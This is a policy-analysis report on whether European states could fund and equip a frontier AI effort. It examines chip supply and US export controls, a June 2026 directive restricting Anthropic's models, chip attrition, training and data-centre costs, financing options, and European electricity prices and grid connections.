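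### How sellers divide scarce chips

Chip companies commit to buying supplies and production capacity long before they can deliver chips. Nvidia's quarterly report for October 2025 listed about $50 billion of these commitments. In the same month SK Hynix, the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, said it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026. Even a well-funded latecomer can't easily get more accelerators made, because processors, memory and packaging are all scarce.

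The largest customers also order in advance and sign contracts lasting several years. Nvidia then decides who gets its chips first. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and avoided sending them to customers whose data centres weren't ready. A government with money but no powered building could therefore lose its place in the queue.

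Barczentewicz (2026), in *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, expects severe shortages of advanced chips, memory, networking parts and packaging until at least the end of 2027. AI developers and hyperscalers have also booked much of the computing capacity available for rent, so Europeans must accept the market price. The developers can afford to outbid others. Barczentewicz cites SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew almost fivefold within a few months and had passed $44 billion by the spring.

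The paper comes from the International Center for Law & Economics, which receives money from companies on several sides of the debate. It opposes EU rules that would reserve cloud contracts for European providers. A chip shortage supports its case, because Europeans shut out of American clouds could not quickly buy their own chips. But ASML's full order book also points to a shortage, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe material shortages of AI chips and memory.

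The US government may also give American buyers priority. When it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, it required Nvidia to certify that enough chips remained for American customers, according to GMF's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2026). It has set no such condition on sales to Europe, but it could if the shortage got worse.

### Prices and waiting times

Nvidia doesn't publish list prices or delivery dates for large systems, so outsiders estimate them. In 2024, HSBC analysts expected a rack of 72 GB200 chips to cost about $3 million, or roughly $42,000 per chip. The table uses that price and counts each GB200 as 2.5 H100s. Current prices may well be higher, because memory has become much more expensive since then.

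| What the order is for | H100-equivalents | GB200 chips | Cost at the 2024 estimate | Share of world stock, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 32,000 | 12,800 | $0.5 billion | 0.2% |
| 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days | 480,000 | 192,000 | $8 billion | 3% |
| A one-gigawatt site | 1.2 million | 480,000 | $20 billion | 8% |

Past orders are the best guide to waiting times. During the 2023 shortage, analysts at UBS put the wait for H100s at eight to eleven months, and by February 2024 it had fallen to three or four. Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia announced a German data centre with about 10,000 chips in June 2025 and opened it eight months later. A European government that ordered 12,800 GB200s today would probably wait six months to a year. For hundreds of thousands of chips, deliveries could easily extend into 2028.

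A government in a hurry could instead rent or buy chips that someone else has already installed. It would have to pay enough to make the current users leave, and it would need a well-run cluster. SemiAnalysis ranks companies that rent out AI computing by reliability, networking and storage. Only three companies based in the EU (Nebius, Scaleway and Gcore) reach its top three tiers.

### The diffusion rule and its tiers

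In January 2025, during President Biden's last week in office, the US Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The 18 countries in the top tier could have imported without limit. They included Britain, Norway and ten EU members, among them France, Germany and the Netherlands. The other 17 EU members and Switzerland were in the second tier.

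A second-tier country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s in total between 2025 and 2027, according to PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*. Polskie Radio's *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in ‘second tier’* (2025) mistakenly described this as a yearly limit. A country could double the limit through an agreement with Washington.

Even the basic allowance would have been enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 58 days, but it could not have filled the gigafactory Portugal now wants, which would have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents.

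The Baltic states warned of artificial divisions in the EU's single market, in a joint statement published by Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Law Society of Ireland's *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU* reports that the EU commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič argued that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

The limits never took effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

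### The rules now in force

The Commerce Department formally repealed the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026 and introduced new controls aimed mainly at China. Exports of advanced chips to about 45 countries now need a licence, whoever the buyer is, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are the latest additions. The list does not include any EU member, Britain, Norway or Switzerland.

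One part of the new rule still applies to European data centres. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or about twenty other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. If the data centre can't or won't say who its customers are, the Commerce Department presumes that the supplier knew.

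The control also covers data-centre customers that train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A European developer with large Chinese clients could therefore put its chip supply at risk.

The US government could extend the licence requirement to Europe without asking Congress. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department can also tell individual companies by letter that they need a licence for certain customers or destinations. In April 2025 it used such a letter to stop Nvidia selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, with immediate effect. Three months later Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences.

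WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department has the legal authority to regulate rented computing. The department previously advised that cloud services fell outside its rules, and Congress has not passed the bill that would clearly cover them. These doubts would not help a European buyer whose chips were still in Taiwan, because the department's power over shipments is much better established.

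### A $40 billion pledge and three letters of intent

In August 2025 the EU and the United States published the outline of a trade deal. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) records that the EU "intends to purchase at least $40 billion worth of US AI chips". The EU also plans to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, after which the United States "will endeavour to facilitate such exports".

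At the HSBC price, the $40 billion in the U.S.-EU chip deal would buy about 950,000 GB200s, or 2.4 million H100-equivalents. Šefčovič said the deal would give Europe a steady supply. But CNAS's *What the U.S.-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means* (2025) points out that the deal doesn't guarantee supply or provide a mechanism for funding and allocating the purchases.

According to Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025), the framework's wording suggests that the United States would not export the chips until the EU had tightened its security rules. That would be stricter than American law, which doesn't require licences for European buyers.

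Four days after the joint statement, in which the EU promised to buy American chips, Trump threatened countries that tax or regulate American technology companies with new tariffs and restrictions on chip exports. The Commission replied that Europe had a sovereign right to regulate its own economy. Trump has not carried out the chip threat against Europe.

To follow up the trade deal, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm before opening the gigafactory competition in July 2026. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) says the letters are meant to give the winning consortia seamless access to hardware, but it mentions no volumes, prices or delivery dates. A letter of intent normally states what the parties hope to do and leaves the obligations to later contracts. The Commission won't buy the chips itself,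 so each consortium will have to negotiate its own order.

The letters may still help a consortium persuade a supplier to consider its order when chips are scarce. Having three suppliers also gives bidders some bargaining power over price. But all three are American and would have to obey a US export ban.

Adra, a European association for AI, data and robotics, warns in its *Open Letter* (2026) that a gigafactory that gets most critical components from one foreign supplier remains vulnerable to outside shocks, however open its software is. It asks the Commission to consider this concentration when evaluating bids. Bidders can do little about it in this round, because no European company makes a comparable accelerator. Chinese chips are a poor substitute, because the US Commerce Department warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked violating American export rules.

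### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models, one of them Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The order reportedly arose from concern about the models' hacking abilities, since an earlier preview had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help.

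Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The department authorised release to some trusted partners in June, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

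The order made existing European fears more credible. After Washington briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine in 2025, officials in Brussels began to discuss an American "kill switch" for technology, according to Tech Policy Press' *Washington could activate a kill switch to terminate European access*. In a report presented to the European Parliament in June 2026, the Commission warned that dependence on foreign cloud and AI computing providers endangers Europe's operational autonomy (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*).

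Distrust has also affected talks about supply. In November the United States wanted to turn Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, into a wider economic security pact. EU governments objected that the definitions were vague and that the pact could limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent countries negotiate guarantees of access. These guarantees would be more useful if they covered chips as well as models.

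The episode is good evidence that the US government can act quickly and that an alliance does little to protect a customer, but it is weaker evidence that the government would cut off chips. The directive was about what two particular models could do, and the government backed down within three weeks. Blocking chip sales to Europe would cost American companies tens of billions of dollars and would need a different justification.

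Anthropic could end access to its models at once because they ran on computers it controlled. If Nvidia refused to deliver more chips, however, those already in Jülich or Bristol would keep working.

### What happens to chips already in Europe

An accelerator can run without its maker's permission. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches, and the software needed for training works without a connection to the company. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews a digital licence. If such chips were adopted, future purchases could be cut off after delivery.

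Under the November rule, the United States claims legal control over chips after delivery. A foreign data centre needs new American authorisation if it starts using its chips to serve restricted customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A government could order its own laboratory to ignore the rule, but a private operator that did so would risk losing future chips and its American business.

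If updates stopped, a team could keep using the software it had. Over time it would miss security fixes and support for newer tools, and it would need engineers who could write replacements. Keeping the cluster off the internet would reduce the security problem. Russia is a partial precedent. Nvidia stopped selling there in March 2022, but a year later the state-controlled bank Sber, which already had two supercomputers with Nvidia chips, released its GigaChat language model. The cut-off was incomplete, though, because Russian buyers obtained some chips through other countries.

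Spare parts are a slower problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. It traced about 220 of them to the accelerators or their memory. Over a year, that rate would affect about 9% of the chips:

(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 0.09

Many of those chips probably worked again after a restart, so 9% is a pessimistic figure for permanent losses. The table applies both 9% and a milder 3% to RAND's count of 123,000 H100-equivalents in Europe.

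| Chips lost each year | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 119,000 | 112,000 | 106,000 |
| 9% | 112,000 | 93,000 | 77,000 |

Even the lowest estimate is more than twice what a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs. Power supplies, pumps and network parts fail too, but technicians can repair servers with parts from broken ones. Failures become more common as machines age, so the estimates are less reliable towards the end of the period. Italy's Leonardo supercomputer still runs on A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

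Chips usually become outdated before they wear out. If frontier runs grew 4.5-fold a year from 10^26 FLOP and Europe received no new chips, after about eleven months the 123,000 H100-equivalents would be too few to complete a frontier run in 90 days. Losing 9% of the chips each year would shorten this to about ten months. A European stock of 750,000 would last around two years by the same measure, and better training methods could extend both periods.

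### An open race and a breach

In an open race with normal trade, a European state's access to accelerators depends mostly on money and time. A state that orders enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run waits perhaps six months to a year, and it can hire a team and prepare a building in the meantime. If its first model is disappointing, it can order more chips and try again. The main risk is that a dispute with the US government cuts off supply before most of the chips have arrived.

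A European state that broke an agreement supported by the United States should expect sales to stop as soon as anyone noticed the breach. The November rule gave suppliers 30 days to complete shipments already on their way, but a rule made in response to a breach might not allow even that. Smugglers could supply some chips, as they have to China, but a state trying to buy tens of thousands this way would risk revealing its plans.

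The accelerator stage of the breakout would then take no time if the state already had enough chips, and otherwise could not be completed. JUPITER could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in four months without new chips. A 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP run would take it five years, and the German government couldn't shorten that by spending more. If the agreement had also frozen the frontier, old chips would remain useful until they broke.

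Chips that Europe buys lawfully now could shorten a later breakout. A state that expects a strict agreement therefore has a reason to buy early, and the other parties have a reason to count Europe's chips before signing.

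## Can European states and firms pay for a frontier effort?

European governments could easily pay for one frontier model. The computing for a final training run of 10^26 FLOP and the experiments before it would cost $0.5 billion to $2.2 billion. A longer effort with its own one-gigawatt data centre would cost about $50 billion to $75 billion over five years, or 2% to 3% of what EU members spend on defence. Matching the spending of the leading American developers every year would be much harder, and European private investors are unlikely to provide the money.

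### One model

A government without enough chips of its own could rent them. A 10^26 FLOP run takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $100 million to $210 million at $1.50 to $3 an hour, the price range in Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

The final run is a small part of the cost. Denain and Wu took the research computing budgets that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they listed on the stock market, and compared them with the estimated training cost of the models each released soon afterwards. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of the budget at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. At OpenAI in 2024 the share was 9.6% of about $5 billion. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that never came out. The full computing cost is therefore

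research computing cost = chip-hours × hourly price / final run's share

| Size of final run | Final run | With experiments and other research |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | $0.1–0.2 billion | $0.5–2.2 billion |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $0.3–0.6 billion | $1.4–6.5 billion |
| 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | $1.6–3.1 billion | $7–33 billion |

The low figures use MiniMax's share and the lowest price, and the high ones use OpenAI's share and the highest price. A follower should need fewer experiments because it can see what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's figures fit that idea but Z.ai's don't, and three companies are too few to show whether it's right.

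Renting computing capacity at short notice may also cost more than $3 an hour. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded its supply this year, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at significantly higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

### A data centre and a team

A state that wanted to train one model after another would probably want its own chips. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports Bernstein analysts' estimates for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips: $3.4 million for the computing hardware and $2.5 million for the physical infrastructure around it. At those prices, a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $8.2 billion, of which $4.7 billion is for hardware and $3.5 billion for infrastructure. The $3 billion to $5 billion often quoted for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators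 is therefore about right for the hardware alone. The cluster would have about as much computing power as 250,000 H100s and could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 12 days.

A one-gigawatt site would hold almost five times as many chips. It costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Other estimates of the construction cost range from Bernstein's $35 billion to Nvidia's $50–60 billion. The estimates differ partly because a gigawatt can refer to the power for the servers alone or for the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but only about $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power.

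Replacing the chips costs more than running them. Epoch AI converts the purchase price into a yearly cost, including a return for investors, by charging 24% of the price of servers and networks and 13% of the price of buildings. Its totals imply about $24 billion for the first and $14 billion for the second:

0.24 × 24 + 0.13 × 14 + 0.9 ≈ $8.5 billion a year

The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. These figures are based on American prices for construction, land and electricity.

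The table gives the cash a government would need, without a return for investors.

| Item | At the start | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| One-gigawatt data centre | $38 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Replacing servers and networks every three to five years | – | $5–8 billion |
| 1,000 staff | – | $0.5 billion |
| Data and expert labelling | – | $0.3–1 billion |

The last two rows are rough assumptions. The staff figure allows $500,000 per person. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers. That left $2.9 billion for salaries, marketing and everything else. Most of the data a developer needs is public, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative identifies expert labelling as the expensive part. Surge AI, one of the largest labelling companies, reportedly earned over $1 billion in 2024 from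 a small number of developers. Experiments have no separate row because they would run on the same chips.

Over five years, the total is about $50 billion if the first chips last the whole period, and about $75 billion if the state replaces them once. At $1.14 to the euro, that is €9 billion to €13 billion a year.

### Keeping up with the leaders

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed ahead of a planned share sale. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year. At least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

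Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing costs at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter and finds that they are quadrupling each year. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* supports the quarterly figure. It reports that nine-month computing costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of $18.8 billion, including about $9.8 billion in the third quarter. If two-thirds still goes on research and training, Anthropic now spends about $26 billion a year on them, compared with the $10 billion to $15 billion a year that the European effort described above would cost. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

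Costs at the frontier multiply by 2 to 3.5 every year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At that rate, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost between $8 billion and $43 billion in three years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concludes that no mid-sized country could sustain a frontier programme alone without something like a wartime economy. It recommends that countries pool their funding, because the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people use it, and ten countries can therefore split the cost of training one model.

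The Brussels think tank Bruegel argued in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024) that catching up was already beyond EU budgets. It put the cost at $162 billion a year by assuming that each of nine EuroHPC supercomputers would get 600,000 chips at $30,000 each, all replaced annually. No European project needs nine such machines, and AI chips have stayed useful for much longer than a year. A state content to stay a year or so behind would also pay far less than the leaders, as long as training keeps getting more efficient.

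### American and European investment

The four largest American hyperscalers planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) had forecast nearly $700 billion from the hyperscalers. At $740 billion a year, the four companies would spend enough to build a one-gigawatt data centre every 19 days. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) forecasts that capital spending will pass $1 trillion in 2027.

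| Spending or funding | Amount |
|---|---|
| Four largest US hyperscalers' capital spending, 2026 plans | Up to $740 billion |
| OpenAI's funding round, March 2026 | $122 billion |
| Anthropic's funding round, May 2026 | $65 billion |
| One-gigawatt European effort, five years | $50–75 billion |
| All private AI investment in Europe, 2025 | $21.8 billion |

The figures for the two funding rounds come from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the European total comes from *Europe*, a study by the Dutch technology investor Prosus. Europe's record year for private AI investment brought in about a third of what Anthropic raised in one round. Mistral's €3 billion in 2026 would pay for less than a tenth of a one-gigawatt site.

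American developers also borrow on a scale that no European one has attempted. Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centre plans in November 2025, when its yearly revenue was running below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind those plans and explains how the largest deal works:

1. Investors commit $34.5 billion to a company set up for this purpose.
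2. The company buys Google's AI chips as they become available and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the chipmaker Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt.

Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected part pays 8.5%. The 2.75-point gap overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the protected lenders also get their money back first.

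A European government could take Broadcom's role by guaranteeing a developer's debt, which would use little public money unless the developer failed. Cutting the interest rate on $38 billion of debt by 2.75 percentage points would save about $1 billion a year. But investors still want revenue. Anthropic borrowed between five and six times its yearly revenue. At the same ratio, Mistral's $1 billion in yearly revenue would support less than $6 billion of debt, enough for a cluster of about 70,000 GB200s.

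### Why European investors are more cautious

In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi found that EU households saved €1,390 billion in 2022, against €840 billion in the United States. But much of that money sits in bank deposits. Most EU countries pay pensions out of current contributions, so they have no large pension funds to invest. Pension assets equalled 32% of GDP in the EU in 2022, compared with 142% in the United States and 100% in the UK. The Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden held most of the EU total.

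Pension funds and insurers also put very little into young companies. Prosus puts the share at 0.12% and calculates that raising it to 3% would release about €100 billion. One reason is that EU rules make insurers hold more capital against unlisted shares than listed ones. Even if the rules changed, these investors would probably take years to move that much money, and AI would get only part of it.

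The funding shortage appears as companies grow. Young AI companies raise almost as much in Europe as in the United States, $4 billion against $5 billion. At the late stage, European companies raise $12 billion and American ones $141 billion. Prosus describes this gap as nearly nine to one, but its figures give a ratio of almost twelve to one. American investors lead 73% of large European rounds, which makes the companies easier to fund but gives foreign investors more influence over them. Prosus invests in European technology and would gain from more generous funding, but its figures agree with older ones from Bruegel, which reported that the EU attracted only 6% of global investment in AI start-ups in the first half of 2024.

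Each European country has its own company, tax and insolvency law, which makes it expensive to expand or invest across borders. Prosus supports EU-Inc, a proposed company form that would be valid across the EU, but also wants common rules on stock options and employment.

Europe also has few technology companies that could fund a laboratory out of profits. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, more than four times the annual sales of ASML, Mistral's largest shareholder. Microsoft and Google can also sell AI through products that hundreds of millions of people already use. Bruegel's strongest objection is that public money can replace missing investors but not products with that reach. The objection matters less if a government wants the model for security, because the government is then the customer.

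### How much of the pledged money is new?

In February 2025 von der Leyen launched InvestAI to mobilise €200 billion, enough to pay for several frontier efforts, but most of it was private money that the EU didn't control. €150 billion was to come from private investment firms, some of them American, which had said a day earlier that they would set aside that amount for European AI over five years. The other €50 billion was to come from the EU, which said it would start with existing programmes such as Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, so much of it was already budgeted. The EU has so far committed about €1 billion to the gigafactories, the best-known part of InvestAI.

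The €109 billion that President Macron announced the same week is also mostly private and foreign. The United Arab Emirates promised €30 billion to €50 billion for a campus in France, and the Canadian investor Brookfield promised €20 billion. These are real plans for new data centres, but the French government could not spend the money on training a model.

The next EU budget could provide more money. In July 2025 the Commission proposed nearly €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, including a competitiveness fund of about €409 billion. A little over €50 billion of that fund would go to digital technology, which covers chips, networks and cloud services as well as AI. A five-year frontier effort would use up nearly all of the digital funding, which could not be available before 2028.

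In Dublin on 13 November 2026, von der Leyen told EU leaders that Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). Nobody has yet said where the money would come from. Two weeks later the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15% by 2030, as EUbusiness reported in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026).

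If world capacity grows steadily as Europe 2031 forecasts, it will reach about 220 gigawatts in 2030, and a 15% share would be 33 gigawatts. Europe has about two. At $30 billion to $38 billion per gigawatt, the other 31 would cost between €0.8 trillion and €1 trillion, far more than von der Leyen's estimate for all of technological sovereignty. Private companies would have to pay for most of it. A breakout needs much less, since a one-gigawatt site would be under half a percent of the world's capacity in 2030.

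### Could governments simply borrow it?

The European Defence Agency estimates that EU members spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025. The one-gigawatt effort would cost 2% to 3% of that amount each year, or less than 0.1% of the EU's GDP. At a 3% rate, borrowing the €33 billion to build the site would cost about €1 billion a year in interest.

European states have borrowed far more for threats they considered urgent. SAFE, the EU's €150 billion defence loan scheme, is at least twice the five-year cost of a frontier effort. But SAFE couldn't fund one, because governments have already claimed all the money and the rules allow no more than 35% of a product's components by value to come from outside Europe, which would exclude most Nvidia clusters.

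Germany could probably pay alone. In March 2025 its parliament approved a €500 billion infrastructure fund and exempted most defence spending from the constitutional limit on debt, less than three weeks after the parties proposed it. The exemption also covers intelligence services and the protection of computer systems, so a government could argue that it applies to a frontier model built for national security. France and Italy have less room to borrow because their governments already owe more than a year's GDP. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds about $2 trillion, and 2% of that would pay for a one-gigawatt site, but the fund may invest only abroad and the government limits how much it withdraws each year.

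A single state could therefore raise the capital if it had the political support. Secrecy would make this harder, because a government breaking an agreement could not ask private investors for help, and parliaments and auditors would notice billions in new spending. But the government could do a 10^26 FLOP training run on machines it already owned for little more than the cost of electricity and staff.

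### Slow approval, uncertain returns and lost time

Approving a loan scheme is faster than spending the money. EU governments adopted SAFE within weeks, but the Commission endorsed the first national spending plans only in January 2026, ten months after proposing the scheme. The EU's pandemic recovery fund, proposed in May 2020, made its first payments in August 2021. A national government can move faster, but it usually needs the Commission's approval under state aid rules to support a company.

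Lenders and voters would also ask whether they would get their money back. Anthropic's accounts give evidence for both answers. In the first half of 2026 it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. But it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and it has signed commitments worth about $895 billion. Its net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half is less relevant, because $72.4 billion of it came mainly from accounting for the company's own rising value, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A European latecomer would have to win customers from Anthropic while competing with cheap open-weight models, so a government should probably treat the money as security spending rather than count on a profit.

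Paying a premium can get a state rented chips sooner, as Anthropic found, but money does less to speed up construction. At the American sites that Epoch AI tracks, companies with all the money they needed still took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of building to reach one gigawatt. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. If that cost scales with size, a state could spend an extra $5 billion to open a one-gigawatt site a year earlier and still break even.

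### What experts rank first

Most bodies that have ranked Europe's constraints put something else ahead of money. In April 2026 the EU's AI Office convened the Expert Forum on Frontier AI, whose members come from AI companies, investors, universities, think tanks and governments. The forum published findings from over 100 experts in July. They named computing infrastructure and the energy to power it as the most urgent priorities for the next two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). They placed growth capital in a second group, with legal certainty about training data and the ability to attract and keep researchers.

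That ranking doesn't fully separate capital from computing, because developers need capital to pay for computing. The experts also said that private investment drives frontier development everywhere, and that a credible European effort depends first on removing the barriers that make Europe unattractive to investors. Some also wanted governments to back a few risky projects.

RAND researchers Andersson Lipcsey and Negele name chips, power and political coordination as the three bottlenecks, and do not include capital. An earlier study by Negele and colleagues does list the small share of AI funding that reaches EU start-ups as one weakness among several. For data centres generally, the Carnegie Endowment ranks the time needed to get power first, ahead of energy costs and tax incentives.

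Prosus disagrees and attributes the gap to a lack of capital, not of talent or ideas. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive likewise said his doubts about a gigafactory were due to the financing terms. Both were talking about private investors who need a return. The RAND researchers asked what would stop Europe from training a frontier model at all, which is closer to the question a government would face once it had decided to pay.

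## Do electricity prices or grid connections slow Europe more?

Grid connections slow Europe far more than electricity prices do. Europe's higher prices add roughly 5% to the yearly cost of a large cluster but cause no delay for a government willing to pay. Connecting a large new site to the grid in one of Europe's main data-centre regions can take seven to ten years. But a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 50 megawatts, which some European sites already have.

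### What electricity costs now

Energy-intensive industries in the EU paid on average about 100% more for electricity than those in the United States in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage*. The often-repeated figure of 158% more for European industry is out of date. The think tank Bruegel calculated it for 2023, when prices were still coming down from the energy crisis, according to Infostart's *Durva energiaárak* (2026). In 2024, the averages for energy-intensive industries were 11.5 US cents per kilowatt-hour in the EU, 6.3 in the United States and 4.7 in Norway, the newspaper Dawn reported. The gap between the EU and the United States was therefore $52 per megawatt-hour, or about €46.

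The gap between European and American electricity prices has probably widened this year. Starting in March, the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz temporarily cut off nearly a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas supply. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, EU wholesale electricity prices in the second quarter were more than 30% higher than a year earlier, while American prices hardly changed.

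The table gives average wholesale prices for that quarter and what a 150-megawatt cluster's electricity would cost over a full year at those prices. The German, French, Norwegian and Swedish figures come from SMARD's *Slight increase in generation and consumption* (2026), an official German market review, and the other European figures come from the forecasting firm AleaSoft. The American figure, $48, comes from the IEA's *Prices* and covers the first half of 2025.

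| Market | Wholesale price per megawatt-hour | Yearly bill at 150 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About €42 | €55 million |
| France | €53 | €69 million |
| Spain | €55 | €73 million |
| Nordic average | €68 | €90 million |
| Southern Sweden | €81 | €107 million |
| United Kingdom | Over €90 | Over €118 million |
| Germany | €95 | €125 million |
| Southern Norway | €96 | €127 million |

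French nuclear power cost only about €11 more than American electricity, and the price difference between France and Germany was nearly as large as the gap the IEA reports between Europe and the United States. Norway's power is cheap mainly in the north, because the south trades a lot of electricity with Germany and Britain.

Wholesale prices leave out network charges and taxes, but energy and supply made up 63% of an energy-intensive company's bill in the euro area in 2024, and network charges only 12%, according to Arlia and Hutchinson's *Drivers of electricity prices across households and energy-intensive industries*. Smaller businesses pay much more. They paid an EU average of €180 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, with €90 in Finland and €270 in Ireland, according to The Brussels Times' *EU electricity prices for businesses drop, but Nordic nations see sharp rises*. But those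 figures cover customers using at most 2,000 megawatt-hours a year, and the cluster in the table would use more than 600 times as much.

Some governments subsidise large users. Italy lets industrial companies buy power at a fixed €65 per megawatt-hour if they commit to expanding renewable energy. Britain plans discounts for data centres in AI growth zones where wind farms produce more than the lines can carry south. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists discounts of £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North-East. A 500-megawatt site in Scotland would save about £105 million a year.

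### What the price gap costs

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators drawing 150 megawatts all year uses

150 megawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 1.3 million megawatt-hours, or 1.3 terawatt-hours

At a gap of €50 per megawatt-hour, the European owner pays about €66 million more a year than an American one. At the prices and yearly charges given earlier, 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and their building cost about €1.4 billion a year, so the extra electricity cost adds a little under 5%. GB200s would draw closer to 210 megawatts, which raises the extra cost to €92 million, or just under 7%.

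The extra electricity cost is small for a single training run. At the same 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 32,000 H100s use about 104,000 megawatt-hours in 90 days. This adds around €5 million in electricity costs, while renting the chips would cost $100 million to $210 million.

Electricity prices matter more to a company that serves models to many users, because serving continues all year and a competitor in Texas can serve the same customers. If Europe had the 21 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031, a price gap of €50 per megawatt-hour would cost its operators about €9 billion a year. Expensive power also makes old chips uneconomic sooner, because they need more electricity for the same work, and electricity is one of the largest remaining costs once the chips are paid for.

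OpenAI can choose the cheapest country for its next data centre, which helps explain why it cited energy costs when it paused Stargate UK. A government that wants a model under its own control has fewer places to put a data centre and less reason to care about a 5% difference in cost.

### How a site gets connected

The details vary by country, but a large data centre usually goes through these steps:

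1. The developer asks the grid company for a certain number of megawatts at a certain place.
2. The grid company calculates whether its lines and substations could supply that much at the busiest times, counting everyone who has already reserved capacity.
3. It offers a contract with a connection date and a list of the equipment it has to add.
4. The developer accepts and provides a financial guarantee.
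5. The grid company gets permits for new lines and substations, orders the equipment and builds them.

The last step usually takes longest. In 2025 grid companies were waiting up to four years for large transformers alone.

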